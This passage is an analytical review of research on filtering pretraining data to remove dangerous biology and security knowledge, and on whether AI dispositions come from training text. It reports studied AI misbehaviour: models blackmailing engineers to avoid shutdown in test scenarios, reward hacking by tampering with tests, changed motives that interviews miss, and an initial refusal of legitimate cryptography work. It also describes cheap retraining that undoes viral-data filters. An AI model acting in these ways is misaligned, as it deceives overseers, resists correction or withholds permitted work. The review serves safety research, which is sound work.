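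| Method | General | Biology | Medicine | Tokens needed to catch up on medical text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with negative examples | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

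Negative examples made the filter about 20 times as hard to undo, and the advantage grew with the size of the model. The advantage was smaller on medical questions than on medical text. After further training equal to 0.08% of pretraining, the model with negative examples did at least as well on the questions as the one with token filtering.

Maiwald and colleagues calculated that restoring their largest protein model's performance on viral proteins took at most about $80 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Most of the relevant protein data is public, unlike the texts that O'Brien and colleagues had in mind.

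### Damage to neighbouring fields

Removing medical knowledge also removes some knowledge of biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, both kinds of filtering raised the loss on biology questions about a third as much as on medical ones. With negative examples, the increase for biology was only about a seventh of the increase for medicine. General knowledge declined much less in every case.

Removing one field does more damage to a model's performance in another when the two fields share more. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing every viral protein left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. When they removed only some families of viruses, the damage was mostly limited to those families. Medicine and biology share far more than these groups of proteins do, including much of their vocabulary.

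The damage would be worse if a neighbouring field relied on the removed one for methods as well as facts. If most of the documents that demonstrate some laboratory calculation are about dangerous organisms, filtering them out will also take away the model's ability to do that calculation in harmless biology. This loss would hardly affect average scores on school and university questions.

A filter can also miss text that helps a model in the removed field. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, which isn't quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. A statistics textbook might help a model interpret a clinical trial without containing a medical word. Filtering text by its measured influence on the model's ability in the field would be more precise, but nobody has done this in a full pretraining run.

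### Medicine, biology and Spanish as stand-ins

None of these studies removed a truly dangerous ability, because the models were too small to have had one. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the baseline passed 50% on the full version of WMDP-Bio. That test measures factual knowledge, not whether a model could help someone plan or carry out complicated work.

The stand-ins are also much larger than the real target, hazardous material, which is a tiny fraction of ordinary text. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter removed a fifth of the corpus to remove medicine, and biology made up almost 4% of the tokens in Wikipedia. A smaller target could be easier to remove, since there is less of it and the model loses less along with it. It could also be harder, because dangerous virology shares its subject, words and methods with vaccine research, so a classifier can't separate the two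 as easily as Spanish and English. I don't see how results on medicine could settle which of these effects matters more. A larger version of *Deep Ignorance* could, if the baseline were good enough at practical tasks for a loss of ability to be measurable.

### What developers do now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering effective against some undesired capabilities and promising for open-weight models. It also notes that filtering such large datasets is expensive, and that filters make errors and can lower the quality of the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, which suggests that computation need not be a large part of the expense.

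According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers already use some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter had worked.

Anthropic has since described its own experiment in filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compared several classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents a classifier flags with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus. Anthropic instead used a small model trained for the task, which scored 0.94. It then trained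 pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes more ordinary filtering, which removes duplicates, sexually explicit material and personal data from a model's pretraining corpus. It leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Both models have open weights, so the finding that $80 of computation can undo such a filter applies to them most directly. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control who can obtain the models or the data for retraining them.

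## Whether missing knowledge makes a model less dangerous

Filtering out dangerous data only helps if a capable model needs that data. A model that reasons well might recover the missing knowledge without retraining. Someone could give it the relevant documents, or it could infer facts from hints in the remaining text. It might also work them out from scratch, as a researcher does. How much filtering helps depends on what makes a field dangerous, which differs a lot between biology and computer security.

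### Giving the model the documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, and these models could still answer questions about biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. Small models with an outside memory rely on the same ability to use information supplied in the prompt. An agent with web search can fetch the papers itself. Filtering therefore does little to stop anyone who can find and recognise the right document.

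Finding the missing knowledge may be harder than that experiment suggests, because each question came with the abstract that answered it. In a real project, the model would have to find the right source itself. A model that has never learned a field may search for the wrong thing or fail to notice that a paper is out of date. Rathi and Radford's filtered models had trouble telling texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease, which would make it harder to choose among search results. Those models were small, though, and a stronger one could start by reading a textbook.

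Some practical knowledge isn't in any document. An experienced technician knows which step of a procedure usually fails and what the failure looks like, and much of this never reaches a journal. A filtered model can't find it by searching, and an unfiltered model won't have learned it from text either. The lack of this knowledge makes biology harder to misuse whether or not the training data was filtered.

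### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

Deleting every statement of a fact from the training data can leave evidence for it in other text. For example, descriptions of standard laboratory protocols might contain evidence for a hazardous fact about a pathogen. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can combine such evidence during training.

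In their best-known task, they gave five large cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these cities and known places at least 2,000 km away. One example put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney. No training example named the real city, and the distances contained some noise. A single distance places a city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another place, usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third determines which point is correct.

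Afterwards, the researchers asked about the cities without giving distances in the prompt or leaving room for written reasoning. The ten fine-tuned models gave the right city 56% of the time on average. When the models had to choose a typical food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%.

Another task used coin flips. Each training example showed the result of a single flip, and the model later had to judge whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. The share of heads in n flips typically strays from the true figure by about 0.43/√n. To land on the right side of 75% nine times out of ten, that error has to be small enough for 0.05 to equal 1.28 of them, so

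n ≈ (1.28 × 0.43/0.05)² ≈ 121

A few examples were not enough to identify the coin a model had trained on, so the model had to combine evidence from across its training data. The models' answers were often wrong, but the probabilities they gave still leaned toward the correct answer. From these probabilities, Treutlein and colleagues could identify the coin in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all eight with GPT-4.

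GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given, so the ability may grow with scale. But the ability was unreliable. Models that had seen only inputs and outputs could often state a simple rule such as "add 14", but they struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that generation were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

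The city task is also easier than recovering a filtered field because GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is, what people eat there and how far it is from Sydney. It lacked only the link between Paris and a new name. A model trained without medicine lacks the underlying medical facts too. Consistent with this, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance on biothreat questions even though the filter must have left some hints in the corpus.

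Later work has mostly looked at related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned to always choose the risky option then described themselves as risky. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer immediately, a model has to work out the year internally. Evans's reading list calls recent experiments by Ryan Greenblatt a notable update on earlier work about such questions. But combining two facts that a model knows is different from reconstructing facts it doesn't know, and nobody has published a test of whether a leading model could rebuild a field of knowledge that its developers had removed.

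### Working it out afresh

New discoveries can't be in the training data, so they directly test how far a model can get by reasoning. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message comes from its supposed sender. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed it in two rounds over two years without finding the weakness.

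Several copies of the model worked together on the problem, with access to published research and mathematical software. One copy dropped the decisive idea too early, but another made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas.

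Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength by the number of steps an attack needs. For a small version of HAWK, the discovery reduced the expected number from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. A machine that performs 2³⁰ (about a billion) steps a second would have needed about 540 years before the discovery and just over four minutes after it. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and no product used HAWK.

No filter could have removed this attack from the training data, because the attack didn't exist yet. But Mythos Preview had plenty of background knowledge. It began with an extensive review of the literature, and mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible. The model went a step beyond a well-documented field by finding that symmetry, but rebuilding a field from nothing would take a great many such steps.

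Being able to check the answer by computer also mattered. The agents ran the HAWK attack from start to finish and saw that it worked. Anthropic had more trouble checking a second result, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, because the full attack takes far too much computation to run. The model found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the two results very different in quality.

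In the AES work, the researcher had to contribute little technical knowledge. At first the model wouldn't attempt the problem, on the grounds that AES was too well studied for anyone to improve on earlier attacks. Over the three days that led to the main idea, the researcher sent three substantive messages, all essentially telling it to keep looking for something new and difficult.

In biology, testing an idea usually requires laboratory experiments, which take days or weeks, need materials and skilled people, and often fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. A model that can test thousands of guesses overnight in software can't do the same with living cells. Reasoning is therefore a much better substitute for missing knowledge in fields where checking is quick and easy, such as mathematics and computer security.

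### Dangerous facts and dangerous skills

Computer security poses a further problem for filtering, because much of the danger comes from general ability. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its security skills, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment.

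Outside tests support the claim that this was a large jump. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which draws on about fifteen benchmarks, calls the model a major advance in turning flaws into attacks. These tests confirm the skill, but only Anthropic knows how the model was trained.

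The skill is hard to filter out because people learn it from ordinary programming. Suppose a program lets users request a range of records, and it checks where the range ends but not where it begins. A programmer who notices this can add the missing check, while an attacker can use the gap to request private records. Both have worked out what the code does with an unexpected number. A filter that removed all the text that teaches this would remove most of what makes a model useful to programmers. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at attacks also made it better at repairs.

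Even if the model was "not explicitly trained" for this skill, it may well have read a lot about security in pretraining, and nobody has trained an equally strong model without that text. Roland and colleagues could delete a cybersecurity module from their network, but the network was too small to find unknown flaws even with the module. It is reasonable to infer that a filter can't isolate this skill, but no experiment has shown it.

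Causing harm with biology depends more on specific facts and practical detail, such as which procedures work and under what conditions, than on general intelligence. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their filter succeeded because the knowledge it removed is precise and appears in only a small part of the corpus. A very intelligent person who had never studied biology could not work out this knowledge by reasoning alone.

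Threats depend on both specialised knowledge and general competence, to different degrees. An attack on a particular factory's control system may require facts about the equipment that appear in only a few manuals, and a biologist relies on statistics and careful troubleshooting as well as facts. How much a model's missing knowledge reduces a given threat depends on how much of the work a capable generalist could do without the specialised text.

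### Genome models trained without certain viruses

Evo 2, a widely used model of DNA, is a rare case in which developers left out a whole category of training data for safety, including the sequences of human viruses. The model learned to predict the next letter of DNA from about 9 trillion letters. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that leaving out this data made the model worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at related tasks.

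Two groups then retrained the 7-billion-parameter version on viral sequences to see how much ability came back. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*) retrained it on 110 viruses and tested it on 12 others. As a control, they retrained a second copy on viruses that infect only bacteria. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*) used larger collections and varied how closely the test viruses were related to the training viruses.

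| Test | Evo 2 as released | After retraining | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black and colleagues: perplexity on the retraining viruses | 3.84 | 2.16 | 3.73 (control) |
| Black and colleagues: perplexity on 12 other viruses | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.73 (control) |
| Black and colleagues: classifying mutations in an unseen virus | about 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.8 (specialised tool) |
| Wei and colleagues: correlation with measured effects of mutations | 0.03 | 0.16 | similar (unfiltered protein model) |

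DNA has four letters, so blind guessing gives a perplexity of 4. Evo 2 was therefore hardly better than guessing on human viruses. Retraining lowered the loss by about 0.83 bits per letter on the viruses it included, but by only about 0.11 bits on the others, so much of the improvement was specific to the sequences in the retraining data. On the 12 test viruses, the difference from the control wasn't statistically significant.

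The classification score is the chance that a model ranks a mutation with a given property above one without it, so guessing would again score 0.5. A score of 0.59 is a real recovery, since the retraining data included nothing from the virus in question, but the model was still much weaker than a tool built for the task.

Wei and colleagues found that the ability came back quickly for close relatives of the viruses used in retraining. For more distant relatives, it came back slowly in one family and did not improve significantly in another. Removing only a few species from the training data therefore achieves very little, but if a developer removes a broad group, more data is needed to restore the ability.

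Wei and colleagues also found that a simple formula fitted to the filtered model's internal activity predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the retrained model did, with a correlation of 0.16. They take this as evidence that the filtered model already had some knowledge of viruses before retraining. Evo 2 may have learned general rules about genes from other organisms that also apply to viruses, much like inferring a fact from hints. But the same method gave a correlation of about 0.10 with Llama 3.1, a language model not trained on DNA, so much of the apparent knowledge must have come from the examples used to fit the formula.

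All these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the ranking of mutations, and Wei and colleagues say that the model's abilities are not readily exploitable. The unfiltered model was poor at the task too, which makes the comparison with it less alarming. These experiments show that leaving out data is a fragile safeguard, but not that retraining Evo 2 makes it dangerous.

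### Cost, delay and control over the data

Defenders of filtering can accept most of this, because it may be enough for a filter to make misuse slower, more expensive and easier to notice. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black agree that filters slow or deter people but argue that the delay is shrinking. One of them, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used a coding agent to repeat the Evo 2 retraining in a weekend.

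If computing and programming are becoming cheap, data may be the remaining obstacle. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, cost around $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. They think data may also be a strong bottleneck for harmful uses, though a small dataset might be enough for a narrow task. O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling a hazardous dataset relates to the benefit of training on it.

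Filtering data out of a model's training is of limited use if anyone can download that data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports on a proposal to control access to the most worrying pathogen data. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of its proponents, says that legitimate researchers should have access but anonymous users should not. *Know your scientist* proposes that researchers apply for biological AI tools through their institutions, which would confirm who they are and vouch for the intended use. Such controls work best on new data, since nobody can take back copies of data that is already public.

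The ability to use supplied documents can even be an advantage when a company runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model and keep the removed knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher, for example, would get full answers that an anonymous user would not. If someone tricked the model into ignoring its instructions, it would have much less to reveal. This arrangement fails if people can find the same facts by searching the web.

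Companies protect against misuse in computer security by means other than removing knowledge. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect security work in conversations with Claude Fable 5 and pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tests. Anthropic describes these safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Because the knowledge is still in the network, the safeguards protect only a model whose weights stay on the company's servers.

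Biology allows a further safeguard that software doesn't, because turning a digital design into a real organism normally requires ordering DNA. Righetti and colleagues recommend requiring suppliers to screen these orders, which would catch some misuse regardless of where the design came from.

### Which threats a filter fits

The case for filtering is strongest when the model is open-weight and its user has little training in a field where harm depends on facts that are hard to find. Such a person can't easily judge which documents to give the model, and no company monitors how they use it. Filtering also helps with a hosted model if the developer controls what the model can look up.

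Filtering is much weaker protection against a well-funded group with its own specialists. They already have the facts and want a model for speed, programming and analysis, which a good filter is designed to preserve. For computer security, the sceptics are probably right about nearly every kind of attacker. Neither a filter nor a classifier would be effective for an open-weight model with the skills of Mythos Preview, so defenders would have to repair their software before attackers got such a model. For this reason, Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers.

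The relevant measure of a filter's protection is uplift, the amount by which a model improves people's success at a practical task. Multiple-choice tests can't measure this. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials in biology. Such trials measure the danger of a complete model. To measure the effect of a filter, researchers would need a second model, trained in the same way on filtered data.

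Suppose that people working on a harmless laboratory task succeed at a rate of p₀ with only the internet, p_U with the unfiltered model and p_F with the filtered one. The share of the uplift that the filter removes is

(p_U − p_F)/(p_U − p₀)

Suppose participants succeed 20% of the time without a model, 50% with the unfiltered model and 26% with the filtered one. The filter then removes 24 of the 30 percentage points of uplift, or 80%. Researchers should then repeat the trial with both models able to search the web and read any documents the participants can find. If the filtered model's rate rises to 44% and the other two rates stay the same, the filter removes only 20% of the uplift, and the missing knowledge offered little protection.

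A similar pair of models could settle the question for computer security. Researchers would train one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without texts about security, keeping all the ordinary code. They would then give both models the same programs and count the previously unknown flaws each finds. If the counts are close, the danger comes from general programming skill. If the filtered model finds far fewer, filtering can separate more of the skill of finding flaws from general programming than the sceptics expect.

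## Whether a model's dispositions come from its data

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. In fictional test scenarios in 2025, models from several AI companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues note in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). The training data is one possible source of such behaviour. Novels, films and research papers describe machines that resist their makers, and a model writing in the role of an AI may imitate those machines.

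Training a network only on brackets, automata and proofs would give it no such story to continue and no information about the fears that a blackmailer exploits. If dispositions come from text, excluding most human writing from a model's training data should therefore make the model safer.

### A model that knows nothing about people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) calls for more research on AI systems that contain no model of what people want or how they think. Suppose a system designs a city's transit network, and planners inspect the design before anyone builds it. A design that looks good to the planners probably is good if the system knows nothing about them, but a system that has learned what they approve of may have found a design that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which is a worse test of students who have practised on past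 papers than of those who have studied the subject.

They also worry about programming mistakes. A system that starts hiding its activities will hide them better if it can predict what people overlook. And if a bug reverses the sign of a system's goal, the result is much worse when the goal was to satisfy human preferences than when it was to solve puzzles. They suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program is much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video.

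Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a similar idea, "STEM AI", in 2020. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internals to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else.

Both proposals came with serious caveats. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a transit network is for people, so it's hard to state the task without describing them, and that puzzles reveal something about whoever designed them. They also think that modelling people may be the best way to do many tasks well. Hubinger expected that a sufficiently powerful STEM AI could still come into conflict with people, because more resources and less interference help with almost any goal. Such a model could also build a second model that does consider the outside world. It also couldn't help with AI safety research, which requires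 thinking about people.

Nobody has built a broadly capable model this way. The evidence comes from smaller changes to what models read.

### Adding and removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on different text about AI. Each model was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more selective material in a late phase of pretraining called midtraining. The baseline used ordinary text. For the second model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI by discarding 9.3% of the web text. The other two used the ordinary text plus millions of documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the tokens. AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents were written in forms such as research papers, news articles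 and film plots, and explained why the AI had chosen one action over another.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against what developers and users intend. The added documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

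| Text about AI | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples lowered the rate by 36 points on the first set and 34 on the second, while removing text lowered it by only 14 and 18. A model with both changes did about as well as one with only the good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that the examples helped more because in many of them the AI considers the harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered model's training data almost never showed an AI facing such a choice.

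Guessing would score 50%, so the baseline's 45% is close to chance. Ordinary web text gave the model no strong overall leaning towards misbehaviour on these questions, and the bad examples added only six points on one set and nothing on the other. The result is therefore better evidence that text can teach good behaviour than that stories about evil machines cause bad behaviour.

The good examples also closely resembled the test, with about 2,800 of them for each question in the first set. The fall to 6% on the second set shows that the model hadn't just memorised answers, but those questions covered similar risks in the same format. Stories about virtuous AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well.

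All four models then received the same post-training on sample conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Without that prompt, the model with good examples did so 13% of the time, slightly more than before post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety conversations, which mostly concerned users' harmful requests rather than an AI's own conduct.

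The timing of the good examples mattered less than one might expect. When they appeared only in the last 1% of training, with about a tenth as many documents, the rate after post-training was 15%. The good examples lowered the average score on seven ability tests by two to four points.

### How deep the effect goes

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

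On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In tests where the copies acted as agents, their averages didn't differ significantly. The amount of reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the documents did. OpenAI used no safety training and only about 340 million tokens of documents, so using more documents, or adding them earlier, might still work.

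Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later examples override a motive learned from text. In their invented world, a model assigns ships to trade routes and can either follow a charter of rules or seek profit by choosing the cheapest ship. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens, half ordinary text and half documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice.

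When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, this model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so an interview wouldn't have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues cite work by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in which some effects of training on text about good behaviour lasted through reinforcement learning. But the experiments with ships suggest that a model can have thorough knowledge of a principle and still stop acting on it after a few contrary examples.

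### Traits carried by numbers

Choosing text by what it says also assumes that readers can see what a text will teach. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found an exception, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Give a model, the teacher, a trait. For example, a prompt tells it that it loves cats.
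2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on what is left, without the prompt about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before, even though no cat appears anywhere in its training data.

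The effect is less mysterious when teacher and student start from the same parameters. Call these θ₀, and let δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, this change shifts the teacher's outputs by about Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move by

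Δ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the step size. The inner product of this movement with δ shows whether the student is moving towards the teacher:

δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. In an invented example with two parameters, the trait is δ = (0.1, 0.3) and the prediction of the next number depends on the parameters through J = (1, 2). The teacher's output differs from the student's by 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. With η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.07, 0.14). If the second parameter also controls the model's preference for cats, the student has picked up almost half of the teacher's change in that parameter by copying numbers. In a network with a different starting point, the same parameter may do something else, so the guarantee no longer holds.

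Even so, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between different networks. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how much higher their probability of naming it typically was than the matched control's.

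| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median difference among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

The models in the table were small, and long training on numbers had made some students worse at ordinary language. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. One of their students named wolves 50% of the time when the test used the same opening prompt as the fine-tuning, but only 13% without that prompt, compared with 9% before fine-tuning. In their experiments, the effect also vanished when training could change all the parameters instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the parameters, so the added set isn't essential.

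A liking for wolves is harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that number sequences also passed on a tendency to cheat in a computer chess game. The student received the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

Filters that look for bad content can't be expected to stop this. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), student models wrote their own text and learned from a misaligned teacher's probabilities for it. A judge model removed the visibly misaligned passages before training, yet one student still gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 39.3% without the filter. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar failure with records of AI agents' work. Filtering does help when the bad material is easy to see. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers mixed 100 flattering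 business conversations into 900 ordinary ones, and a filter reduced the resulting misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another.

### Why a plain algorithm doesn't pass on traits

A bracket generator opens or closes a bracket with a probability that a programmer set. No trained network produces that probability, so there is no δ for a student to copy. A student can learn the rule and the frequencies, which have nothing to do with cats or shutdowns. The random networks used in neural cellular automata also have no learned trait to pass on, and their individual quirks average out across sequences.

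Whether program-generated data avoids passing on a model's traits depends on where the program's settings come from. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher model produced each number at the start of its answers, then had a program draw numbers independently with those frequencies. These random lists passed on 40–92% of the teacher's preference in one family of models and 5–36% in another. Earlier experiments with larger chat models had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers mostly destroyed the effect. The program was as simple as a bracket generator, but its frequencies came from a model with a trait. Developers can avoid this by setting the frequencies by hand or with a formula.

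Most synthetic training data is more likely than abstract data to pass on dispositions, because language models write it. Chai's software models, for example, could learn to skip tests or hide mistakes if the agents they imitated did so, and they might pick up other traits through subliminal learning if they were closely related to the models behind those agents. A developer who trains on abstract data and then adds model-written text reintroduces both problems.

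### Dispositions that come from rewards

Reinforcement learning can create a disposition that appears in no text at all. Suppose a coding agent earns one point whenever its program passes the tests. Honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, and tampering with the tests succeeds 95% of the time. If the agent tampers with probability p, its average reward is

R = 0.95p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 + 0.65p

The reward rises with p, so training pushes towards tampering regardless of what the model has read.

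What a model has read can still affect how soon the habit forms. Training usually adjusts p through a score z, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the push on z is 0.65p(1 − p). This is about 0.006 at p = 0.01 and about 0.16 at p = 0.5, which is 25 times as strong. A model that has never read about cheating may rarely try it and so learn it slowly, but the push grows once the model has happened to cheat a few times.

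Reward hacking means scoring well through a shortcut that the designers didn't intend. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned reward hacking became misaligned in other ways too. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in conversation, but not when they worked as agents. The wider misalignment disappeared in models trained on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour.

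This is some of the best support for the hope, because it separates two causes. The model learned the shortcut from the reward, but the effect spread to other behaviour only because of an idea it had presumably learned from human text, that something which cheats is bad in general. A model without that idea might cheat on tests and go no further. It would still cheat, though, and cheating by an agent with access to important systems could do a lot of damage.

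Rewards are also becoming a larger part of training. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from methods applied after pretraining, and that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. Interviewing a model may not reveal this habit. Baines and colleagues mention an experimental model called Hacker-Opus, which took destructive actions to earn rewards but looked the same as an ordinary model in conversation.

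### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Removing bad text can also make later training less effective. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The forum's share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100, assigned by an automatic rater.

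| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with toxic text was more toxic than the one trained only on clean text before any correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. When toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data, the results after steering were worse, though still better than with clean text alone.

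Steering changes a network's internal activity while it generates text. Li and colleagues found the 30 attention heads that best distinguished toxic text from harmless text, and shifted their output away from the toxic direction. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical vocabulary, pushing the activity 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units away from medical vocabulary. An overlap of 0.4 would halve this side effect. In a tiny artificial network, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern overlapped more with others, and that adding examples of it reduced the overlap.

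The results from the language models fit this explanation. Strong steering of the clean model raised its loss on ordinary text from 2.60 to 2.88 and left its toxicity at 19.8. Weak steering of the other model lowered its toxicity to 16.3 with a loss of only 2.65. Strong steering of that model raised its loss further, to 3.23.

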